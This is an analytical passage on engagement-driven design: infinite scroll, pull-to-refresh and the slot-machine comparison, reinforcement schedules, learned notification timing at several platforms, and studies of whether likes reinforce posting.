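The laboratory result is good evidence that a model's output reflects the haste of the people it learns from. The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence because the two systems differ in many other ways. Neither shows that fast reactions are easier to predict than slow ones or measures whether users end up worse off.

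### Which self to believe

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues is deliberately simple. Its items are interchangeable draws from one pool, and a user's tastes never change, so it can't represent habit formation. It also assumes that the user knows how much she stands to gain from a visit, so she leaves the platform before her average visit harms her. A user who believed p was 0.8 when it was really 0.95 would expect to gain 6 from each session but would lose 9, and she might keep coming back for some time.

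The user in the model also cannot influence what she sees, except by staying away. By contrast, in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the user's reflective self can steer the software by engaging less often with what it does not want. Someone who wants calm music for work, but tends to let livelier music play for longer, can start the livelier music less often until calm music becomes the better choice for a platform designed to maximize session length. This gives users some power, but it takes continual effort.

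The most disputed assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. The model gives no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure, so every item after the reflective self loses interest is a pure loss by definition. If the pleasure of each such item counted for 0.5, the user's net benefit at p = 10/11 would be 5 instead of zero. Maximizing engagement would still bring it down to zero, at p = 20/21, because 0.5 is less than the 1 that her time is worth elsewhere. If the pleasure counted for 1 or more, the extra items would not make her worse off, and the argument against them would fail.

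Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to theories that treat people as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later and picked more unhealthy ones when they chose in the late afternoon, presumably because they were hungrier then. The time of day seems a poor reason for the difference, but that doesn't establish whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake. Infante and colleagues also see no reason to expect slow reasoning to produce complete and consistent preferences on its own, since it evolved later than the fast processes and may mainly assist them. *The Inversion Problem* itself grants that automatic responses are usually valuable and sometimes better than deliberate ones.

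Defenders of such theories reply that the theories need no inner agent. If a woman cares about her sleep, stays up watching videos and regrets it as soon as she puts the phone down, then her own attitudes give grounds for calling the last hour a mistake. This seems right for clear cases, and Infante and colleagues nearly concede it when they allow that a two-part model may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. People who keep deleting an app and reinstalling it look similar. Many others are harder to classify. A study cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that more than half of social media sessions conflicted with another important goal, yet in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), people who reported problems with their use rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than other users did.

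Engagement and welfare can diverge even if the user doesn't have two selves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. Users choose by a weighted mix of the two, so they may pick a tempting item over a more enriching one. But somebody still has to decide what counts as enrichment. For example, one of the three researchers ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later, and it is not obvious whether the mistake was ordering the film or failing to watch it.

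## Infinite scroll, pull-to-refresh and the slot-machine comparison

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, an item that appeals to the user's impulsive self leads her to the next one before she has considered stopping. The page design also affects how often she has to consider it. Infinite scroll removes the decision about whether to load more that she would face at the end of a page. Critics often compare infinite scroll and pull-to-refresh, the downward drag that loads new posts, to a slot machine. Designers created both features by hand and say they were trying to solve ordinary problems of convenience.

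### How the two features came about

At least two groups came up with infinite scroll independently. In 2005 Hugh Williams, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago were working on image search for Microsoft's MSN. In *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)*, Williams (2012) recalls that they went through records of how people used search sites over a pizza lunch. Users stayed on the first page for about 75% of web searches but only 43% of image searches, which then showed about twenty images a page. One user had gone past page twenty before clicking on a picture of a chocolate cake. To spare people the clicking, the three built a page that kept loading images as the user scrolled, up to a limit of 1,000.

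Aza Raskin's company, Humanized, had the same idea for a news reader in 2006. His colleague Atul Varma argued that clicking through to another page makes people think about navigation instead of what they are reading. *No more "more" pages?* (Matt, 2006), a design blog post, quotes him adding that the interruption "gives them the opportunity to leave the site", which they often take. A reader commented under the post that a pause at the bottom of the page can be useful because it makes people think about what they are really looking for.

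Raskin now regrets the invention. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he says he was blind to how others would use it and estimates that people waste half a million lifetimes a month on scrolling. At 75 years per lifetime, that is about 330 billion hours a month, or more than two hours a day for each of five billion people, so the estimate seems to count nearly all scrolling as waste. He may well not have foreseen the scale, but Varma's argument shows that Humanized already knew page breaks let readers leave and regarded this as a flaw to remove.

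The feature also measurably benefited the sites that adopted it. Microsoft's Live.com reported in 2006 that people looked at more search results after it removed the "next page" link. In 2008 the programmer Paul Irish released a plugin that added infinite scroll to blogs, and the Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02* quotes his claim that it kept users on a site "far better".

Loren Brichter created pull-to-refresh in 2009 for Tweetie, a Twitter app, mainly because he could not find room for a refresh button. Twitter bought the app the next year and the gesture spread. Brichter told the Guardian's Paul Lewis (2017), in *'Our minds can be hijacked'*, that he never intended it to be addictive, though he agreed "100%" with the comparison to a slot machine. He was puzzled that it had lasted, since apps can now update themselves. He preferred to compare it to the "close door"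 button that people just like to push in lifts whose doors close automatically.

### How the comparison spread

The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote about slot machines long before smartphones existed. According to *Brain Cells in the Avian 'Prefrontal Cortex'*, he held that whether players keep playing depends on the schedule of reinforcement, the rule that determines which responses bring a reward, and hardly at all on whether they gain or lose money overall.

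Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, did much to apply this idea to phones. In a post reported in B&T's *Ex-Googler Attacks Tech World For Hijacking People's Minds*, he wrote that people who check their phones for notifications are playing a slot machine. In IBTimes UK's *Is social media hacking your brain?* he explained it as a lever that sometimes delivers an exciting reward. He told Lewis that pull-to-refresh works the same way, and that the possibility of disappointment makes it so compulsive. The comparison is still in use. After verdicts against social media companies, which Meta and Google are appealing, an NPR story carried by KQED drew on the work of Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who studies the features that hold people at video slot machines and on apps.

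Some designers took the idea from behavioural psychology. The consultant Nir Eyal taught app makers to vary rewards to create a craving, and *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a 2020 review, notes that Tinder's co-founder Jonathan Badeen acknowledged that behaviourism inspired the dating app's algorithms. Harris thinks that companies mostly experimented with ways to hold attention and sometimes found effective designs by accident. A friend at Facebook told him that its notification icon was originally a discreet blue and nobody used it, so the designers tried red and everybody did. The story is third-hand, but if it is accurate, the designers chose the colour by its results, much as they would in an A/B test.

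### The four basic schedules

Skinner came upon schedules of reinforcement around 1930, when he was running short of food pellets one Saturday afternoon and stopped rewarding every press of a rat's lever, and the rat pressed more. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, reported a much larger programme of experiments, mostly on hungry pigeons that pecked a key for food. They recorded about a quarter of a billion responses over more than 70,000 hours. They used no statistics because the differences between schedules were large enough to see in the response curves.

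On a ratio schedule, the reward comes after a certain number of responses. On an interval schedule, it comes with the first response after a certain amount of time. The number or the time can be fixed, or it can vary unpredictably around an average.

| Schedule | What brings the reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 100th peck, for example | A pause after each reward, then fast, steady pecking |
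| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of pecks, averaging 100 | Fast, steady pecking with little pause |
| Fixed interval | The first peck after 5 minutes | A pause, then pecking that speeds up as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | The first peck after an unpredictable time, averaging 5 minutes | Moderate, steady pecking |

A textbook figure of Skinner's pigeon data, Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, shows that ratio schedules produce faster responding than interval schedules, and that unpredictable rewards produce steadier responding than predictable ones. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules*, describes an experiment in which four pigeons worked on a variable-ratio schedule and then, in a separate part of the session, on an interval schedule that replayed the timing of the food they had earned. The birds still pecked faster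 on the ratio schedule, so the amount of food they get does not fully explain the difference in speed.

One reason responding is slower on interval schedules than on ratio schedules is that interval schedules reward waiting, since the next response is more likely to be rewarded after a longer pause. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* compared an ordinary interval schedule with one that removed this advantage, and found slower responding on the ordinary one. Baum argues that rewarded waiting cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the very high response speeds on ratio schedules.

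### Swiping and checking

Gambling rewards players on a schedule that *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* calls random ratio, a close relative of variable ratio in which every play has the same chance of winning. Swiping through a long list of videos resembles this. If a viewer likes one video in five, and the good ones are scattered at random, each swipe has a 20% chance of bringing up a video she likes. She needs five swipes per good video on average, but about one in nine runs of ten swipes will contain nothing she likes.

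Checking for new likes is different, because they arrive with time however often she looks. Baum gives waiting for an expected email as an example of a variable-interval schedule. The formulas for the two schedules show how much extra effort brings in each case:

ratio: R = B/n

interval: R = 1/(t + 1/B)

R is the number of rewards per hour and B is the number of responses per hour. On the ratio schedule, n is the average number of responses per reward. On the interval schedule, t is the average time before the next reward becomes available, and this simple version assumes responses come at random moments.

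With n = 5, a hundred swipes an hour bring 20 good videos and two hundred bring 40. Now suppose the next like takes half an hour to arrive on average. Checking once an hour gives 0.67 rewarding checks an hour, four checks give 1.33, and twenty give 1.82. Sixty give only 1.94, and more checking can't raise the figure above 2. Real likes also accumulate, unlike the pigeon's food, so one check at bedtime would collect them all.

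The formulas lead to different predictions for swiping and checking. If swiping follows the ratio pattern, it should be rapid and persistent while the feed is good, then become erratic and stop when good videos get too rare. Ferster and Skinner called this breakdown ratio strain. In one set of pigeon data that Baum discusses, it began when food came less often than about once every two and a half minutes. Checking should be slower but continue even when rewards are very rare, since interval schedules keep animals responding at a low rate however seldom food comes. A person could therefore abandon a dull feed within minutes and still open the app several times a day to look for messages that hardly ever arrive.

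Pull-to-refresh can fit either description. In an app that lists posts chronologically, pulling loads whatever people have posted since the last pull, which makes it an interval schedule. A ranked feed can often show a different selection even when nobody has posted anything, so a second pull may turn up something rewarding when the first did not. In that case, pull-to-refresh is closer to a slot machine's lever.

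### Evidence for the schedule claim

The direct evidence is thin. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026), a review of research on status and the brain, rates the direct brain-imaging evidence on the pursuit of prestige online as limited or extrapolated. It treats social feedback on platforms as a possible amplifier of older status mechanisms, not a demonstrated cause. Likes and messages arrive irregularly, but so do the rewards of fishing and conversation, and irregularity alone does not make a variable-ratio schedule.

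Usage data do not settle the question either. *Citizens Versus the Internet* cites an analysis of four large data sets in which social rewards helped to predict when people posted, but this finding does not cover scrolling or checking. *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming* (2017) found "negative aging" among 44% of a music service's users, meaning that the longer a session had lasted, the less likely it was to end soon. Sessions may gather momentum, but someone who listens briefly on the bus and for hours at work would show the same pattern without it, because after half an hour only the work sessions are still running. Music also keeps playing without any response from the listener, so neither schedule describes listening well.

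Even for gambling, the role of the reward schedule is less certain than the popular comparison implies. Behaviour rewarded only some of the time usually persists longer after the rewards stop than behaviour rewarded every time. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites research in which frequent gamblers were slower than recreational ones to give up unrewarded responses, but the same research described the evidence on gambling as sparse. Long practice at gambling may also have caused the slowness. Pigeons trained on a task like a slot machine won 45.5% of the time and staked nothing, so playing always made sense for them, unlike for most people in a casino.

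A direct test of Harris's claim about disappointment would show two groups the same videos, with a good one in every fifth place for one group and the good ones placed at random for the other. If unpredictability keeps people watching, the second group should swipe for longer. The experiments described below vary autoplay and ranking instead.

### Removing the stopping point

Infinite scroll and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, remove a moment when the user would otherwise decide whether to continue. They could therefore lengthen sessions even if every item were equally good and perfectly predictable. This explanation differs from the slot-machine comparison and partly conflicts with it. Lewis suggests that slot machines would be much less addictive if gamblers did not pull the lever themselves, while the worry about autoplay is that viewers do not have to do anything.

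The best evidence on stopping points comes from television. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix users in the United States to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared their viewing during the study with the previous six months.

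Turning off autoplay on Netflix shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes, from a usual average of about 56, and lengthened the gap between programmes by 24 seconds. Daily viewing rose in both groups, probably because the study made people think about Netflix, but it rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. Series made up 86% of viewing time, and autoplay typically starts the next episode of a series the viewer has already chosen. Turning it off therefore changed how viewers got to the next episode but left the reward much the same, so the result is good evidence that autoplay has an effect separate from uncertain reward.

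The study does not separate the effect of having a chance to decide from the effect of having to find the remote. One participant described both, saying that reaching for the remote three times made it obvious that this was the third episode. Some of the lost minutes may have been time spent asleep, since several participants used Netflix to fall asleep and the records do not distinguish sleeping from watching.

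The participants also did not agree that autoplay was a problem. Before the study, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, although 62% were reluctant to have content continue automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off.

The result may not apply to feeds. Viewers notice when a television episode ends, while a feed offers a possible ending every few seconds. TikTok users also swipe to get each new video. The Netflix researchers say some might consider this a form of active consent. They list infinite scroll among the features whose effects others should measure.

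### Checking out of habit

Habit can start the sessions that a missing stopping point then prolongs. People often open an app because they are in a familiar situation, such as waiting for a bus or getting into bed, and not because they expect anything good. Psychologists call such an action a habit when the situation triggers it even if the person no longer wants the result. Rewards help form the habit, but it can continue without them.

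*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* discusses the finding that habits are harder to produce in animals on variable-ratio schedules than on variable-interval ones. This complicates the usual claim that variable-ratio rewards make apps habit-forming. The paper reviews an explanation based on the difference between the two formulas above. More effort always brings more reward on a ratio schedule, whereas extra responses soon bring almost nothing on an interval schedule, so the animal presumably has less evidence that its actions produce the reward. The finding comes from lever experiments, but if it applies to people using phones, checking should become a habit more readily than swiping.

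The engineers in Lewis's article describe something like habit. Brichter admitted wasting time on Twitter reading "stupid news I already know about". Chris Marcellino, who helped build Apple's notification system, sometimes taps the red icons on his apps just "to make them go away". Brichter's remedy was to turn off notifications and leave his phone charging in the kitchen from seven in the evening. These are anecdotes, and the figure Lewis cites of 2,617 touches a day adds little evidence of habit, because it counts every tap and swipe rather than how often people check their phones.

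In the autoplay experiment, turning autoplay off had no detectable effect on the time between sessions. This is what we would expect if habit or free time determines when people start watching and the interface affects when they stop. But with 76 people over less than three weeks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Who sets the odds

The manufacturer of a slot machine sets how often it pays out. People designed a feed's swipe and pull gestures, but nobody sets how often a user sees a video she likes. That rate depends on the ranking model's predictions, the videos available and her tastes, and it can change from one evening to the next.

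A model that ranks videos by predicted response is designed to put the best ones first, not to mix in disappointing ones. If it always succeeded, every swipe would bring up a rewarding video. Ferster and Skinner called this continuous reinforcement, which is the opposite of a gamble. Much of the unpredictability in a feed is therefore probably due to prediction error and exploration. The search could still produce an uneven mix. If a feed with more misses kept people swiping for longer in an A/B test, staff could adopt it without knowing that the misses were the reason.

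*WatchLens* (2026) shows that the order of videos matters even when the interface stays the same. The researchers built a video site with 1,000 popular short videos and varied only the ranking on the viewing page. Ranking videos by similarity to the current one moved all four measures towards longer sessions, and total watch time had the largest relative change. Similar videos are, if anything, easier to anticipate than a random assortment, so greater surprise probably doesn't explain the longer sessions. A simpler explanation is that people who had chosen a video wanted more like it.

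## How push notifications are timed by learning systems

A push notification can reach people while they are doing something else, whereas a feed only affects those who have already opened the app. The software that sends notifications can also send nothing, an option that a feed's ranking model lacks. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes models that determine who gets a notification, when it goes out and what it contains.

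The timing mostly results from a long series of yes-or-no decisions. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes LinkedIn's software, which accepts or rejects each possible notification as it arrives. The software drops a rejected alert about a live video, which would soon be out of date, but it can return a rejected notice about a colleague's birthday to a queue and try again later.

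### The reward

A system designed only to maximize opens will send every notification, because each one has some chance of being opened. Over time, people who get too many learn to ignore them, switch them off or delete the app. Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume* names two measures that conflict for this reason: daily active users, and reachability, which is the number of people who choose to receive notifications.

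A reward could subtract something each time a user switches notifications off. But few people change that setting during any one test, which makes it hard to learn from, and the published systems mostly put a price on sending instead. LinkedIn's reward for each decision is

r = w₁ × visits + w₂ × click − w₃ × sent

Here "visits" counts the user's visits before the next decision, and "click" and "sent" are each 1 or 0. Staff choose the weights, as they do for a feed.

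### Twitter's rule for staying silent

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule for sending Twitter notifications without an explicit penalty for each one sent. Twitter's software regularly went through its users, ranked the tweets it could send each of them and picked one. The new rule then determined whether to send that tweet. It was designed to maximize future opens, each discounted by a factor γ for every notification that came before it.

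The rule needs a forecast of how today's notification will affect the response to later ones. The researchers based this forecast on streaks. A user who has opened the last three notifications has a streak of +3, and if she ignores the next one it becomes −1. In Twitter's records, people on a run of opens were more likely than usual to open the next notification, and people on a run of ignoring them were less likely. One explanation is that good notifications build trust and poor ones reduce it. Another is that some people open notifications at weekends and ignore them on weekdays, which would produce the same streaks without any change in trust. O'Brien and colleagues could not separate the two explanations using the records, so they added a setting, κ, for the share of the pattern they assumed to be causal, and tried several values.

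Let q be the chance that the user opens this notification, given her streak. Let V be the value of her future opens if her streak stays as it is, V⁺ their value after an open and V⁻ their value after an ignored notification. The two options are then worth

send: q(1 + γV⁺) + (1 − q)γV⁻

do not send: γV

Sending is the better choice when

q > γ(V − V⁻) / (1 + γ(V⁺ − V⁻))

With invented values of γ = 0.9, V = 2, V⁺ = 2.1 and V⁻ = 1.9, the threshold is about 7.6%. The system would send a tweet with a 10% chance of being opened and hold back one with a 5% chance. If γ is zero, the threshold is zero too and the system sends everything.

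Twitter tested the rule for 33 days against its existing one, which used fixed thresholds that staff had tuned for six types of user. Some groups also had a higher limit on notifications per day. These are some of the differences from the existing rule:

| Rule | Daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | Unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
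| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| New rule, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| New rule, κ = 0.4 | Unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| New rule, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

With κ at 0.2, the new rule sent fewer notifications and still brought in slightly more people. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably present this as the best result. But sending everything raised daily active users more. It took about 17% more notifications to get roughly 3% more opens, and those opens raised the count because anyone who opens a notification counts as active that day. The feared loss of reachability did not appear either, as there was no reliable difference between any of the groups. Someone who judged by daily active users after 33 days would have chosen to send everything.

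### Duolingo's reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo sends practice reminders daily, so its main problem is choosing which message to send. Staff write the messages and test each new one on a small number of learners before adding it to the pool. The software used to pick from the pool at random. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes how the company replaced this with a bandit algorithm, a method some feeds also use to try out new posts. The algorithm counts a completed lesson as the reward.

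An ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. Duolingo's records of about 200 million reminders confirmed that this would go wrong, because a message persuades people best when it is new to them. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) treats the general problem, in which the reward from an option depends on how long ago the system last used it. Duolingo's solution was to lower the score of any message the learner had seen recently, and to let the penalty fade along the same forgetting curve it uses to model how people learn words. A simplified version of the rule is

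score = a − b × 0.5^(d/h)

where a is how well the message usually does, b is the penalty just after use, d is the number of days since the learner last saw it, and h is the number of days in which the penalty halves. Suppose message A has an a of 6 and message B an a of 4, with b at 8 and h at 3 days. Just after use, A scores −2. It is back to 2 after three days and level with an unused B after six, and from then on it is the best choice again.

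Duolingo learners with very long practice streaks will do a lesson however the reminder is worded, so a message sent only to them looks more persuasive than it is. The company therefore compares each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

Within weeks, Duolingo's live test showed more learners completing lessons more often. The bandit was especially good at bringing back new learners, and tens of thousands of them returned. The engineers' earlier analysis of the 200 million reminders had also shown that the best message depended on the language being learned. A message beginning "Time for", followed by the name of the language, worked very well on people learning Chinese but was usually not the best for people learning English. Duolingo gives no reason for this, and the bandit could choose messages without one. Staff could also use the results of this automated search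 to write better lures themselves. The bandit was at least rewarded for completed lessons, which are closer to what users signed up for than opening the app.

### LinkedIn, Facebook and Pinterest

LinkedIn's first reinforcement learning system for notifications, trained on a week of old records, performed worse than the existing system. It sent 7.72% more notifications, the click rate fell by 7.79%, and 0.69% fewer people visited in a given week. Systems that learn from fixed records tend to overrate actions that rarely appear in them. Once Prabhakar and colleagues corrected for this, the new system sent 1.73% fewer notifications than the existing one and got 0.24% more visits, and LinkedIn rolled it out to all users.

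Facebook's version, described in *Horizon* (2018), estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if sending is worth enough more. Its reward also includes a penalty for each notification sent. The engineers still added a controller that kept the share of notifications sent close to the previous system's, so learning affected which notifications went out more than how many.

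Pinterest gave each user a weekly budget. Zhao, in *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, a talk by one of the company's engineers, starts from a simple estimate of what a notification is worth:

value = (1 − chance of visiting anyway) × chance of clicking

The most active users click most, but they would have visited anyway, and people who have nearly stopped using the site hardly ever click. Notifications were therefore most valuable for casual users, active on about 4 to 15 of the past 28 days. A later model that predicted the gain from each extra message also shifted volume towards these users. It cut push notifications by 5% while raising their click rate by 17% and daily users by around 2%. For Instagram, Meta (2022) reported that choosing whom to notify, and about what, by the added effect reduced volume substantially with no decline in engagement.

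A good notification system targets people whose behaviour a message will change. This differs from targeting a susceptibility, because a casual user may be glad of the reminder. However, visits and clicks don't show whether she was glad to get it.

### Messages about other people

"Four people liked your clip" is a more tempting notification than "time to practise". On the theories of self-esteem described earlier, a like is a sign of acceptance and a new follower is a sign of status. A mention could be good or bad news about either, which is a reason to look. The message also leaves out who the four people were, so the woman has to open the app to find out. The software cannot make anyone like her clip, but it can choose when to tell her, and on quiet days it can send weaker social news, such as LinkedIn's notices about a colleague's work anniversary.

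There is little published evidence that social notifications work better because of these drives. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a notification system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. A version that recommended only videos raised the click rate by 0.998% over the old system, and the full version, which also recommended authors the user might trust, raised it by 1.577%. The full version included another improvement too, so the author recommendations may not explain the whole difference, and the author of a popular video is not a friend. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* found that people who called their own use a problem were more likely than others to respond when someone replied to their comments. The difference was small (0.18 standard deviations), they responded no faster, and they may have had more talkative friends.

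Meta found that Instagram's models could keep sending people notifications about the same friend, because that was the friend they had interacted with most. It now reduces a notification's score for each way in which it resembles recent ones. If the penalties were 30% for the same author and 20% for the same type, for example, a notification that repeated both would keep 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of its score. Meta says the change significantly reduced the daily volume of notifications and raised the click rate. But the models could also send repetitive notifications to people who often watched Stories, so they may have been responding to habits in general rather than to social ties in particular.

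Even a clear difference in open rates would be hard to interpret, since a reply from a friend may need an answer, unlike a practice reminder. Zhao thinks messages from friends should always get through, and Pinterest's budget covers only recommendations. Generic reminders can also stir social feelings. Duolingo sends its reminders from a cartoon owl so persistent that it became a meme, and the company jokes that people probably feel a bit guilty when they swipe one away.

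### Sending fewer, or none

Notifications seem to bring people back to apps. In Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications*, people asked to install a news app and allow notifications reported using it more often than people asked to install it without them. The alerts also increased knowledge of the news in some cases. However, app use was self-reported, and the alerts were about news, which people probably mind missing less than a message from a friend.

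Without notifications, people might check their phones more often on their own. Likes and messages arrive at unpredictable times, so users would have to guess when there was something new to see. Twitter's test provides only weak evidence about this. One group received 13% fewer notifications and had just 0.34% fewer daily users, but the rule had removed the notifications people were least likely to open, and a count of daily users does not show how many times a day each person checked.

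Visits and clicks are also poor measures of well-being. The Facebook users who called their use a problem were 2.6 times as likely as others to have deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks, perhaps partly to stop the notifications. The study could not show whether notifications had contributed to the problem.

### Facebook's year-long test

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected what experts from 15 online platforms know about effects that change over time. One example is a Facebook experiment that filtered out less relevant notifications. People at first spent less time on Facebook than a comparison group, but after a year they were spending more. The filter changed both the number and the quality of notifications, so the later increase may not be due to the lower number itself. The result would fit O'Brien and colleagues' idea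 that every ignored notification makes the next one easier to ignore.

Most A/B tests in the industry run for two weeks or less, and a test that short would have rejected the filter. Reinforcement learning would not necessarily have done better. Suppose a filter loses one minute a day for 60 days and gains one minute a day from then on. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, the gain outweighs the loss only when γ⁶⁰ is more than a half, so γ must be above about 0.988. At 0.9, a common choice in textbooks, the system would reject the filter. "Long-term value" in these systems can therefore cover little more than the next week. O'Brien and colleagues' system planned several days ahead, and they admitted that the right γ might be very close to 1, which is hard to measure and optimize.

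Facebook's result is also unusual. The experts agreed that effects seldom change sign, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. More often, an effect shrinks. When Pinterest tested badges, the markers on an app's icon, daily users rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. That is reassuring about most changes, but the comparison would miss any reversal that took more than two months to appear.

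## Likes and follower counts as rewards for posting

A notification about four likes may bring the woman at the bus stop back to the app. It may also affect whether she posts more clips of her own, which she does less often than she opens the app. A feed needs a constant supply of posts, and most people who post earn no money from it. A popular explanation is that likes reward people for posting and so make them post more, as food pellets made Skinner's rat press its lever more. If sociometer theory is right that self-esteem tracks acceptance, a like should be rewarding.

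Brain research gives some support to the idea that likes act as rewards. *Media use and brain development during adolescence* (Crone and Konijn, 2018), a review, reports that receiving likes in an experimental chat room increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to money and pleasant tastes. This suggests that people enjoy likes, but it does not show that likes change what people do next. There was little direct evidence on that point when *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested it on records of real posts.

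### A model of when to post

Their model comes from research on how fast animals press levers. The poster's only decision is how long to wait, τ, before posting again. Posting again soon takes effort, since she has to find something to film and then upload it, and the model sets this cost at C/τ. Waiting also has a cost, because she could have been collecting approval in the meantime. If R̄ is the net reward she is used to getting per day, a wait of τ days costs her R̄τ. When a post brings in R likes, the model compares them with both costs:

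δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

A positive δ means that the post did better than she had come to expect, and a negative δ that it did worse.

Suppose that C is 8 and R̄ is 2. Her costs for different waits are then as follows:

| Wait | Effort (8/τ) | Approval lost by waiting (2τ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 days | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 days | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Two days is the best wait. If her clips become more popular and R̄ rises to 8, the total is 4 + 16 = 20 for a two-day wait, 8 + 8 = 16 for a one-day wait, and 16 + 4 = 20 for a half-day wait, so she does best to post daily. In general, the total is lowest at τ = √(C/R̄), so a fourfold rise in R̄ halves the best wait.

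R̄ is likes per day after the model subtracts effort. In this example, someone who gets 8 likes per clip and posts every two days has an R̄ of 2, since 8 likes minus 4 of effort leaves 4 for two days. Someone who gets 16 likes per clip and posts every day has an R̄ of 8, since 16 likes minus 8 of effort leaves 8 for one day. Doubling the likes on each clip therefore halves the wait between posts.

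Nobody works this out with a formula. In the model, people find a good wait by trial and error, following three rules:

average wait = e^(policy − αR̄)

new policy = policy + α × (this wait − previous wait) × δ

new R̄ = R̄ + αδ

The policy is a number that sets the person's usual wait, and the learning rate, α, sets how much one post changes it. Actual waits vary at random around the average. Suppose α is 0.01 and the woman, whose R̄ is 2, waits four days after waiting three the time before. Her clip gets 8 likes, so δ is 8 − 2 − 8 = −2. Because the longer wait was followed by a disappointing result, her policy falls by 0.02 and her average wait shortens by about 2%. If the clip had got 13 likes, δ would have been 3 and her average wait would have lengthened by about 3%. The random variation serves the same purpose as exploration in a feed, because someone who always waited two days would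 never find out whether one day was better.

The model predicts shorter waits at higher reward rates on both ratio and interval schedules. Data that fit the model would support the idea that likes are rewards, but they would not show that the unpredictability of likes keeps people posting, as the slot-machine comparison implies.

### A million posts and an experiment

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. About half of them had entered an Instagram photography contest. The others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where fewer people have money at stake than on Instagram. The researchers estimated each user's learning rate, effort cost and starting policy, then compared the model's fit with that of a simpler one in which people post at a steady average rate whatever the response.

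The learning model did better for about 70% of the Instagram users. Users waited about 18% less time, or some eight hours less, before their next post when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was 18% for gardening, 16% for women's fashion and 8% for men's fashion. On Instagram, waits fell by 0.34% for each 1% rise in the reward rate, whereas the square-root rule implies about 0.5%. People seem to have adjusted in the predicted direction, but less than the ideal poster would.

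These records can't show that the likes caused the change. Someone on holiday takes better pictures, gets more likes for them and has more to post, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. So the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between people. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

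This is good evidence that likes can affect when people post. It also suggests that the effect is modest, given that the average number of likes was more than three times as high in the generous half as in the other half. The likes also came from strangers, in a session that offered little to do except post and rate memes.

### Likes on Twitter, with and without depression

A much larger study, *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (Mirea, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), gave a less clear result. It analysed over 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users to test whether people posted more than usual the day after their posts drew more likes than usual, allowing for how much they had posted the day before. It also tested whether this link was stronger in people with depression. The study ran both tests in three groups of users, with a different measure of depression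 in each.

| Users | Measure of depression | Effect of likes on the next day's posts | Extra effect with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,046 | Whether the user had tweeted about a diagnosis | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 601 | One question about the past four weeks | 0.006 (not significant) | 0.026 |
| 1,089 | A standard questionnaire | −0.017 | 0.008 |

The effects, measured in standard deviations, are all small. In the first group, a day when a person's likes were one standard deviation above their norm was followed by a day when their posts were only 0.03 standard deviations above their norm.

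The estimated effect of likes on posting increased with depression score in all three groups. In the third group, however, likes went with less posting on average, so a higher depression score made a negative effect weaker. The estimate was −0.017 for someone with an average depression score and −0.017 + 0.008 = −0.009 for someone one standard deviation above the mean. It reached zero only for people more than two standard deviations above the mean.

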